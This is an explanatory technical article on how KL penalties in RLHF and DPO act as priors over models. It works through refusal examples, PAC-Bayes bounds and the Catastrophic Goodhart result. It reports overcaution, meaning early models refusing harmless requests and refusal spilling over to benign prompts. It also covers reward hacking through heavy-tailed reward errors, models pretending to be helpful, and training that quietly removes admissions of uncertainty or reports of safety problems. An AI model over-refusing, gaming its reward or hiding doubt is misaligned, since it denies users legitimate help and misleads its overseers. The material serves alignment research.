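# What Preference-Optimization Regularizers Assume About Acceptable Models

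## Preference data, reference models and penalties

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training, usually a late one. Developers collect judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and adjust the model to produce more of the better kind. Most versions add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the model it started from. Statisticians call a term like this, which restrains a fit to data, a regularizer. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations as of 2026 use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence as the penalty.

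The penalty is usually included because training without it can push a model into repeated text, sudden changes of language or bad answers that happen to score well. The penalty also helps determine which model training produces, since any finite set of judgments fits many different models.

### From next tokens to preference pairs

A language model reads a prompt x and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. For a response y made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole is a product:

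π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.18. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and have tiny probabilities, so practitioners add the tokens' log probabilities instead of multiplying. The model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, and in this role it is called a policy, written π.

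Before preference training, developers normally teach the model to imitate good answers. In the standard procedure, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), this imitation-trained model produces two responses to each prompt and a human labeler picks one. A preference pair records the prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. Human labelers are no longer essential. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for direct methods now come from a strong model that rates the outputs of other models. A frozen copy of the imitation-trained model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, from which the penalty measures distance.

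Suppose a developer has only ten preference pairs, all for prompts that ask for something harmful, such as a forged prescription. In each pair, one response reads roughly "I'm sorry, I can't help with that, but your pharmacist can explain how to renew it," and the other briskly gives the instructions. The labeler picks the polite refusal all ten times.

To learn from such choices one needs a model of how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, the reward, and that the chance of a labeler preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their scores:

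p(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two responses have a score gap of 0, each is equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 3, the higher-scored response is preferred about 95% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model is an idealization. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that real preferences can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A) and that labelers differ.

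A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the network to minimize the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the pairs. The network learns to score winners above losers, but its scores outside those pairs are extrapolations.

### Two routes to a trained policy

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model first and then trains the policy against it. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

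E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E means the average over prompts x from a training set and responses y that the policy itself produces. The function r is the fitted reward model. The coefficient β, a positive number that the developer sets, fixes how much reward one unit of divergence costs. The KL term, which is also an average over the prompts, has this definition for a single prompt:

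KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], summed over all responses y

Take one of the ten harmful prompts and sort every response into two outcomes, refusing and complying. The reference model refuses with probability 0.2. For a policy that refuses with probability 0.6, and with natural logarithms,

KL = 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.2) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.8) ≈ 0.66 − 0.28 = 0.38

A policy identical to the reference model has a divergence of 0, and one that refuses with probability 0.9 has a divergence of 1.15. Sorting responses into two bins can understate the true divergence but never overstate it, because it ignores changes of wording within each bin. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. The objective uses the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own responses. The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, and using it would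 lower the earlier figure of 0.38 to 0.33.

Now suppose the reward for refusing is 3 points higher than the reward for complying. Raising the probability of refusing from 0.2 to 0.6 then increases the average reward by 1.2. At β = 0.1 the penalty for this change is only 0.04, so training pushes the probability past 0.6. At β = 5 the penalty is 1.9, which exceeds the gain in reward, so the policy shifts much less. Developers cannot sum over all possible responses in practice, so they sample some from the policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

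Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so the policy should stay close to that text. The KL term also preserves variety in the policy's responses. If β is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

The newer route, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which lets one write the reward in terms of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues substituted that expression into the Bradley-Terry model and arrived at a loss that a developer can minimize directly on the pairs:

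L = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] ), averaged over the pairs

Each fraction is a density ratio, the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Beta times the logarithm of this ratio serves as the reward, so it is called the implicit reward. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a polite refusal from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the forged-prescription instructions from −42 to −45. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. Their gap of 0.5 reduces the loss for that pair to 0.47, from 0.69 at the start, when the policy and the reference model were identical. The formula has no separate KL term, and whether the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model is a separate question.

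### Why ten comparisons leave the model open

Under either route, the ten pairs reward whatever separates the winners from the losers. "Refuse harmful requests politely" does. So does "refuse more often", and so does "use the word sorry". If each of these rules gives a winner 3 points more than its loser, each assigns every recorded choice a probability of 95%, and the loss is exactly the same. The three trained models would behave differently on almost anything new:

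| New prompt | "Refuse politely" | "Refuse more often" | "Use the word sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request of another kind | Declines courteously | Declines, perhaps curtly | Apologizes, and may then comply |
| How to kill a Linux process | Explains | Declines | Explains, with an apology |
| A recipe for soup | Gives it | Declines now and then | Gives it, with an apology |

Other rules fit too. If the refusals happened to be shorter than the instructions, "be brief" would do just as well.

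*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies policies in which a weighted sum of features sets the log-probability of a response. It separates core features, on which the preference depends, from spurious features, which only correlate with it. Suppose training adds a points of implicit reward for refusing and b points for saying "sorry". In all ten pairs the winner does both and the loser does neither, so the gap is always a + b. The loss is therefore the same at a = 3, b = 0 as at a = 0, b = 3, or anywhere between. Ten thousand more pairs of the same pattern would still determine only the sum. In the paper's more general setting, the data determine a single solution, but it still relies on the spurious feature, either because that feature predicts the winner directly or because it correlates with a core feature that does. Both causes are properties of the distribution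 the pairs come from, so drawing more pairs from it removes neither.

Different data can help. Moya and colleagues examine ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a spurious feature, with each response labeled the winner half the time. An example is two polite refusals, one with "sorry" and one without. The gap on that pair is b alone, and the loss is lowest at b = 0. But someone has to suspect the word "sorry" before building the pair, and a real dataset contains far more accidental regularities than anyone will think to check.

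Some early models learned something close to "refuse more often". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early policies that gave the same exaggerated responses to every remotely sensitive question. The developers thought they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for help. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes canned replies such as "I can't answer that" from the same line of models. The Linux question in the table is a real example, and Lambert reproduces a reply that declines to harm processes "or any other living being". He adds that system prompts contributed to such failures, and that the failures have since become less prominent.

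Controlled experiments show the same spillover, although several train models to imitate refusals instead of learning from comparisons. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), fine-tuning on toxic prompts paired with safe refusals raised the defense rate of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, above 90%, but also led models to reject more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such errors to innocent wording in the harmful training prompts, which the model learns to treat as a cue to refuse. The "sorry" reading also has some support, since *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that formulaic openings in the training responses make models more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the openings contain no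 refusal.

Even a realistic preference dataset can leave open which responses a reward model will prefer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a network that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs similar to the training data. For the largest size, accuracy on a summarization task was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 candidate responses, they chose differently more than half the time. The models disagreed more as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially under a weak KL penalty.

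Reward models trained on the same preference data can favor different values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, on identical pairs with identical settings. When the models ranked one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version placed words of individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version placed words of love and friendship higher. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two close, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000.

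How well the responses in the data represent those that a candidate policy would produce, called coverage, matters as much as the number of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach only coarse refusal or a preference for a format. The ten pairs have this defect. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares reward models trained on different public datasets and tested on general instructions. Two safety-centered datasets produced fairly large reward gaps but connected poorly to the test distribution, and the models trained on them did worse than one trained on a better-connected dataset.

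### What the penalty adds

The penalty can separate models that the comparisons cannot. Suppose the reference model refuses 1% of harmless prompts, and "refuse more often" would raise that to 10%. By the same two-outcome arithmetic, the change adds about 0.14 units of KL on each harmless prompt. "Refuse politely" doesn't change the responses to those prompts, so it adds no KL there. If the two behave alike on harmful prompts, the penalized objective favors "refuse politely", even though no labeler compared two answers to a harmless prompt.

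In Bayesian statistics, a prior ranks hypotheses by plausibility before the data come in. A penalty ranks whole policies in the same way, with heavily penalized ones at the bottom, and "prior" here means this ranking of models. The ranking reflects an assumption about which changes are acceptable, whether or not the developer intended one.

This assumption can fail. The 0.14 counts only if the prompts used to compute the penalty during training include harmless ones. If the reference model already apologizes in most of its refusals, a policy that gives heavy weight to the word "sorry" may incur almost no extra penalty. In RLHF, the penalty is also applied after the reward model has already learned an interpretation of the preference pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues note that KL regularization does not directly address errors in the reward model. It limits how far the policy can exploit them.

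The survey by Raheja and Pochhi treats regularization as one of three axes along which methods differ, alongside the preference model and the source of the data, but a developer who sets up or inherits such a penalty faces several choices within that axis. The first is the divergence, which can be reverse KL, forward KL or some other measure, and which determines which departures are penalized most. The second is the unit of comparison. A penalty can apply to each next token or to the probability of the whole response, and the difference matters for a word like "sorry", which is a single token near the start of a long answer. The third is the space in which to measure distance. A penalty on probabilities registers only wording, so it can't detect that two differently worded refusals mean the same thing.

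Some of the prior comes from where training starts in weight space, which parameters it may change and how the optimizer moves them. This part remains even when β is zero. The reference model and the prompts on which the penalty compares it with the policy are also choices, and they determine whether the soup recipe counts at all. Finally, a useful test for the ten comparisons would give the trained model prompts like those in the table, where "refuse politely", "refuse more often" and "use the word sorry" lead to different answers.

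## How to read a penalty as a prior and compute what a change costs

DPO relies on the exact solution of the reverse-KL objective, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by an exponential of that response's reward. This solution shows in what sense the penalty is a prior, and developers can use it to calculate how much reward a particular change in behavior requires.

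### The optimum is a reweighted reference model

Take a single prompt and drop it from the notation. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp( r(y)/β ), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) ) ]

This has the shape of a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide each term by it:

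π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β )

Now π* is a proper probability distribution, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* )

Z does not depend on π, so the choice of π affects only the divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting.

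Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gets the same answer by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. This derivation also shows that, at the optimum, r(y) − β log [ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] has the same value for every response, so moving a little probability from one response to another does not improve the objective.

Z drops out when one compares two responses, or two groups of responses with uniform rewards:

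π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] × exp( ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β )

In the forged-prescription example, the reference model refuses with probability 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and refusing has a reward 3 points higher than complying. At β = 5, the odds of refusing grow by a factor of e^0.6, and the best policy refuses 31% of the time. At β = 1, it refuses 83% of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor is e^30, about ten trillion, and the policy practically always refuses. If two responses have equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model at any β.

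The derivation requires Z to be finite, which Fan ensures by assuming that rewards have an upper bound. The reference model must also give some probability to every response the policy might use, because no finite reward can raise a probability of exactly zero. π* is the best of all possible distributions, but a real network may be unable to represent it, and a real algorithm may not reach it.

### Why the objective is a variational bound

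Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the penalized objective as an approximate Bayesian update. The update can be pictured as a filter that takes responses drawn from the reference model and keeps each one with probability exp( r(y) ). This is a valid probability only if rewards are zero or negative, which Korbak and colleagues assume, along with β = 1. Rewards with an upper bound can always be made zero or negative by subtracting a constant from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged.

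If refusals have a reward of 0 and instructions a reward of −3, the filter keeps every refusal and about 5% of the instructions. That is 24% of all draws, and 83% of the kept draws are refusals, the same share as in π* at β = 1. In Bayesian terms, the reference model is the prior, exp( r(y) ) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior, which is the prior updated on the evidence. Z is the probability that a draw from the prior passes the filter.

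Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible texts. But the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, and this gives a lower bound that holds for any policy:

log Z ≥ E[ r(y) ] − KL( π ‖ π_ref ), with y drawn from π

The right-hand side is the training objective at β = 1. For any other β, r/β takes the place of r. In the example, log Z is −1.43. A policy that refuses 60% of the time has an average reward of −1.2 and a divergence of 0.38, so its bound is −1.58. This is 0.15 below log Z, and the gap equals KL( π ‖ π* ). Raising the objective therefore moves the policy closer to the posterior. Fitting a tractable distribution to a posterior by maximizing such a bound is called variational inference.

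Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than compensate for bad reward models, since the loss of variety at β = 0 would occur even with a perfect reward. They also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, so a developer can ask whether a bad result came from the wrong target or from a poor approximation of the right one.

The argument explains the form of the update but gives no reason to think the reference model is a good prior. The algebra would work the same with any frozen model, including one trained to give instructions for forging prescriptions.

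### A prior over outputs and a prior over models

In the Bayesian account above, the hypotheses are responses. The reference model is the prior over these responses, and the trained policy is the posterior.

The other reading is the prior over models, which ranks whole policies. Suppose a developer minimizes a loss plus λ times the KL penalty, where the loss is the total negative log-likelihood of the labelers' choices. Minimizing that sum is the same as maximizing

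exp( −loss ) × exp( −λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) )

The left factor is the probability of the observed choices if π is correct. The right factor acts as a prior over models. The trained policy is then the single most probable model under the posterior, which is a distribution over many models.

The probability of a response under the reference model is different from the plausibility of a policy under the prior that the penalty implies. A response with a reference probability of 0.01 is improbable, but a policy that drops only that response has a divergence of just 0.01 from the reference model. At λ = 1, exp( −penalty ) is 0.99 for that policy and 1 for the reference model, so the two are almost equally plausible. For a policy that refuses 90% of the time where the reference model refuses 20%, the value is 0.32. A developer who hears that "the prior disfavors rare responses" and infers that it prevents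 or encourages their loss has confused the probability of a response with the plausibility of a policy.

In RLHF the policy maximizes an average reward, which is not the log-likelihood of any data, so exp(−β · KL) should be taken less literally as a probability. Doubling the whole objective would square this supposed prior without changing the best policy. The objective still determines how policies rank and how much extra reward offsets a given increase in KL, since neither depends on its scale.

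The KL penalty also does not link one prompt to another. It is an average over prompts, so exp( −penalty ) is a product with one factor for each prompt, and the prompts are independent under such a prior. Learning that the model should refuse to forge a prescription would not change its behavior on the Linux question. If refusals do spread from one to the other, the reward model or the network's shared weights caused it, since the penalty can only resist the spread.

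*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses an actual prior over policies. The agent chooses a probability distribution P over candidate policies to maximize λ times the expected proxy reward (an imperfect stand-in for the real goal) minus KL(P ‖ P₀). The prior P₀ is uniform over the policies that do best on average when one knows nothing about the environment or the goal. By the algebra above, the optimal P is proportional to P₀ times the exponential of λ times each policy's expected proxy reward, so λ plays the role of 1/β.

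They prove that, under their conditions, a highly capable agent with no such constraint ends in catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the real goal. With the constraint and a suitably chosen λ and proxy, even a small amount of information can give a better result than the starting policies. They mention regularizing language models toward a base model as a practical way to constrain capability. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to that penalty, which compares distributions over text, because the theorem limits the distance between distributions over policies.

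### How far the Bayesian reading holds

An ordinary prior loses influence as data accumulate. Suppose a statistician starts with odds of 99 to 1 that labelers are indifferent between refusals and instructions, where the alternative is that they prefer refusals 95% of the time. Each time a labeler picks a refusal, the odds of the alternative rise by a factor of 1.9 (0.95/0.5). After ten such choices the odds favor the alternative by about 6 to 1, and after twenty by about 3,800 to 1.

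The tilted optimum doesn't behave this way, because its formula treats the reward as known exactly. If the fitted reward gap is 3 and β is 5, the best policy refuses 31% of the time whether the reward model was trained on ten pairs or ten million. More pairs make the scores more accurate, but they don't increase the weight of those scores against the reference model. A developer with ten pairs who copies β from a project with 100,000 is therefore trusting the reward more than ten pairs can justify.

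An explicit penalty added to a preference loss can have the same defect. Such losses are normally averages over the n preference pairs. If the penalty has a fixed coefficient λ, multiplying the whole objective by n turns the average into a total log-likelihood and makes the penalty equivalent to a prior proportional to exp(−nλ · KL). This prior tightens as fast as the evidence grows. For its influence to fade with more data, as a prior's usually does, the developer would have to shrink λ in proportion to 1/n.

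β controls how many times the evidence counts. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, a β of 0.1 acts like observing the same evidence ten times. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe the reward as a log-likelihood and the penalty as the strength of the update, so having no penalty amounts to an infinite update. A commenter on their post suspected that penalties in practice are far weaker than Bayesian updating would require, as if the model had seen each example 50 times. That would correspond to β = 0.02 if the reward were a log-likelihood. Reward models are rarely calibrated this way, so a "Bayesian" value of β usually has no clear meaning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that a response has some property and using its logarithm as the reward, which would give the reward's scale a meaning.

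They also point to mode collapse, the tendency of models after reinforcement learning to produce one successful kind of answer and stop producing others that are equally good. The theory allows some loss of variety, because a small β can make π* very narrow. But π* preserves the relative odds of equally rewarded responses, so a loss of variety among those responses contradicts the theory. A developer can test for this by taking two responses that the reward model scores alike and comparing their relative odds before and after training. If the odds have shifted a lot, the algorithm hasn't reached the posterior, and conclusions drawn from the formula are only approximate.

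Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in Anthropic's 2022 training runs, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β. The account also doesn't settle what the model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues note that rewarding helpfulness might produce a model conditioned on "this is a very helpful AI" or one conditioned on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful," because both fit the reward.

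One body of theory does connect a KL term with generalization from limited data. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than on its training data. As *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) explains, they concern distributions over hypotheses rather than single hypotheses. One chooses a prior P over models before seeing the data and a posterior Q afterwards. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard version holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

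expected loss ≤ observed loss + √[ ( KL( Q ‖ P ) + ln( 2√n / δ ) ) / 2n ]

With a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.05, the added term falls from 0.86 for ten examples, where the bound guarantees almost nothing, to 0.03 for ten thousand. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding result for policies, and its complexity term also shrinks as data accumulate. A fixed β does not change with the number of examples.

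The KL from a training run can't stand in for the KL in a PAC-Bayes bound, because the first compares two distributions over text and the second compares two distributions over models. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), for example, applies PAC-Bayes to RLHF with P and Q as distributions over the model's parameters. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) connects policies to distributions over models by writing a policy as an aggregate of many predictors drawn from Q, and it associates the prior P with the existing policy that one wants to improve. On any prompt, the divergence between outputs is at most the divergence between the distributions over predictors, and can be far smaller, so using the training run's KL could understate the bound.

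Suppose P picks either a predictor that refuses everything or one that complies with everything, each with probability one half. Suppose Q picks either a predictor that refuses only odd-numbered prompts or one that refuses only even-numbered prompts, with equal probability. On each prompt, both mixtures refuse with probability one half, so the output divergence is 0. But P and Q have no predictor in common, so KL( Q ‖ P ) is infinite.

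### What a change costs

The prior over models becomes concrete once a developer asks how large a penalty a specific change must incur. Define an event, such as "the response is a refusal," and let the reference model produce it with probability p on some prompt. The divergence of any policy that produces it with probability q splits into three parts:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = [ q ln( q/p ) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ] + q · KL(inside the event) + (1 − q) · KL(outside it)

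The last two terms compare the policies' relative probabilities among refusals and among non-refusals. Both terms are nonnegative, and both are zero if those relative probabilities don't change. So the expression in square brackets is the smallest possible divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The policy that achieves it multiplies the probability of every refusal by q/p and of every other response by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Marklund and colleagues use the same reduction to two outcomes in their proof, and observe that the divergence is close to q ln(1/p) when p is tiny.

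The reward needed for the change is a separate number. At the optimum, the gap in reward between responses inside and outside the event equals β times the change in log-odds:

gap = β × ( ln[ q/(1 − q) ] − ln[ p/(1 − p) ] )

| Change in probability | Smallest KL, in nats | Reward gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 4.50 | 0.92 in favor |
| 0.000001 to 0.99 | 13.6 | 1.84 in favor |
| 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 in favor |
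| 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.0095 | 0.46 against |
| 0.01 to 0 | 0.01 | No finite gap is enough |

The reward gap is larger than β times the divergence because it has to offset the last bit of the change, where the penalty rises fastest. For the move from 0.01 to 0.99, a gap of 0.46 would be enough to offset the total penalty of 0.45, but the objective would be higher at a probability of 0.5.

Suppressing rare conduct incurs almost no penalty. Eliminating something the reference model does once in a hundred responses adds 0.01 nats of divergence, 450 times less than making it almost universal. The divergence needed to make rare conduct almost universal is larger, but it grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. A behavior ten thousand times rarer needs twice the reward gap, 1.84 instead of 0.92. If the rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, labelers prefer the behavior 71% of the time at a gap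 of 0.92 and 86% of the time at 1.84. So at β = 0.1, a moderate preference can make almost any behavior standard if the reference model has some small chance of producing it. The divergence is large only relative to the other entries in the table, and a developer who wants real resistance to such changes needs a larger β.

A more worrying problem is that a policy can almost eliminate a rare behavior with little increase in KL divergence. Suppose the reference model tells users in 1% of its answers that it may be wrong, and labelers slightly dislike this, preferring the confident version 61% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.46. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy admits doubt in only one of every 10,000 answers. This change adds less than 0.01 nats to the divergence, too little for anyone watching the average KL during training to notice.

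The formula depends only on p and q, so it doesn't account for moral importance. If the reference model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and endorses fraud in 1% of them, raising either rate to 99% produces a divergence of 4.50 nats. A policy that stops reporting safety problems is as close to the reference model as one that stops using a rare adjective, provided the reference model did both equally often. Any difference between them has to come from the reward, or from a reference model that already makes the bad conduct very unlikely.

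To cost a change in practice, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. State the change as an event that a person or a classifier can recognize in a response.
2. Estimate p separately for each kind of prompt, by sampling from the reference model.
3. Choose the target q for each kind of prompt and compute the smallest divergence and the reward gap.
4. Average the divergences, weighting each kind of prompt by its share of the prompts on which training computes the penalty, and multiply by β.

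Sampling works poorly for very rare events. At p = 0.000001, it takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An alternative is to write some distinct examples of the behavior and add up their probabilities under the reference model. The sum is a lower bound on p, so it gives an upper bound on the penalty for installing the behavior, though often a very loose one.

The divergence has to be calculated for each prompt before averaging. Suppose the reference model gives a medical warning 99% of the time on 1% of prompts and never elsewhere. Cutting the 99% to 1% produces a divergence of 4.50 nats on those prompts and 0.045 on average. Pooling all prompts first would show warnings falling from about 1% of responses to 0.01%, and would give a divergence of 0.009, a fifth of the true figure. The penalty therefore protects a behavior that is rare overall but consistent on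 certain prompts more than one spread thinly across all prompts. Even so, at β = 0.1, a divergence of 0.045 nats is a penalty of less than 0.005 reward points.

The penalty also depends on which event is made more likely. Suppose that on the ten harmful prompts, where the reference model refuses 20% of the time, only one in twenty of its refusals is polite. Raising refusals of any kind to 99% adds a penalty of 1.54 nats, and the policy that does so with the smallest penalty is still curt in nineteen refusals out of twenty. Polite refusals start at a probability of 0.01, so raising them to 99% adds 4.50 nats. The reward for politeness has to make up the difference of about 3 nats on these prompts. But "refuse more often" also adds the 0.14 nats computed earlier on each harmless prompt, so "refuse politely" has the smaller total penalty once the training mix contains more than about 21 harmless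 prompts for every harmful one.

### When rare responses carry extreme rewards

Raising a behavior's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats to the penalty. Such a small increase in probability hardly matters to training if the behavior's reward is ordinary, but if the reward is enormous by mistake, the policy can collect a great deal of false reward with almost no penalty.

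Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalize and prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. Their result depends on how quickly large rewards become rare under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. This definition includes power laws but not the normal distribution.

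If U is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference model, then for any reward M and any positive ε, there is a policy whose average reward exceeds M and whose divergence from the reference model is below ε. The proof constructs one by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of rewards above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward, and by the divergence formula, the divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With heavy tails, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls toward zero as t rises.

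For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model, and let t be one million and c be 10. The new policy then produces a reward above one million once in 100,000 responses, which raises its average reward by at least 10. The divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the reward instead exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the divergence for the same change is 10 nats.

The exponential-tilt solution also fails here. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, however large, so the objective has no upper limit and there is no optimal policy to compute.

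Kwa and colleagues also assume that true utility is light-tailed, which lets them get from high reward to low quality. A policy that diverges only slightly from the reference model then has almost the same average utility. So a policy can have arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no penalty and no real improvement. The result extends to language models because generating text only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require error and utility to be independent.

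They also prove that the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, utility has no upper limit, and the learned reward has a continuous distribution. Independence is a strong condition, but they show that it isn't enough to assume only that the error averages zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, the error meets that condition but varies only when utility, which follows a standard normal distribution, lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for higher and higher learned reward then drives average utility to 0, because extreme scores come from mediocre responses with large errors.

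Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward model and the training algorithm. A model that reads texts of limited length can give only finitely many scores, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they could look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found a roughly normal distribution. The result for 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Such a large divergence for such a small gain is the opposite of what the theorem describes. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger search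 might find a sequence that gains more reward with less divergence.

The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might still produce real improvement. They are more pessimistic about systems that adjust β to hold the divergence at a target. Once the learned reward is very large, the policy can make its rare exploits more extreme and still meet the target by giving up quality elsewhere.

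Readers of an earlier post on the result, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, objected that some of the extreme responses would normally have to occur during training for the model to learn such a policy, and that rewards that large should be easy to catch as outliers. The post had called it impossible to tell such a policy from the reference model by its actions alone, and the reply changed this to "difficult." The remaining concern was future training methods whose internal rewards people can't inspect. Another reader asked what happens if true utility is heavy-tailed too. The answer was that anything could happen, because a KL limit barely restricts the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. That weakens the prediction of a bad outcome, but the penalty still doesn't give the protection it was supposed to.

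Later experiments produced the failure under artificial conditions. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model whose scores they raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes the tails much heavier. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The labelers' preferences, as the small model had learned them, were the same in every run, and only the spacing of the scores changed.

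In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a policy search for token sequences that exploit an unmodified reward model, which was not given the prompt. Heavy tails appeared without any transformation, and the independent score again rose and then fell. This qualifies the earlier finding that reward models are light-tailed, since ordinary text may not include the sequences an optimizer finds. Both experiments measured quality with another reward model instead of human judges, and the token search differs greatly from normal training. A penalty based on the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily than KL does, gave steadier results. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) offers another explanation, based on reference models trained by imitation, for why policies at moderate KL can have high learned reward but low real reward.

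The simplest defense is to bound the reward. If scores lie within a range R, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000, so behavior that starts with a probability of one in a million can reach at most about 2%. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but they warn that bounding can distort the goal when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

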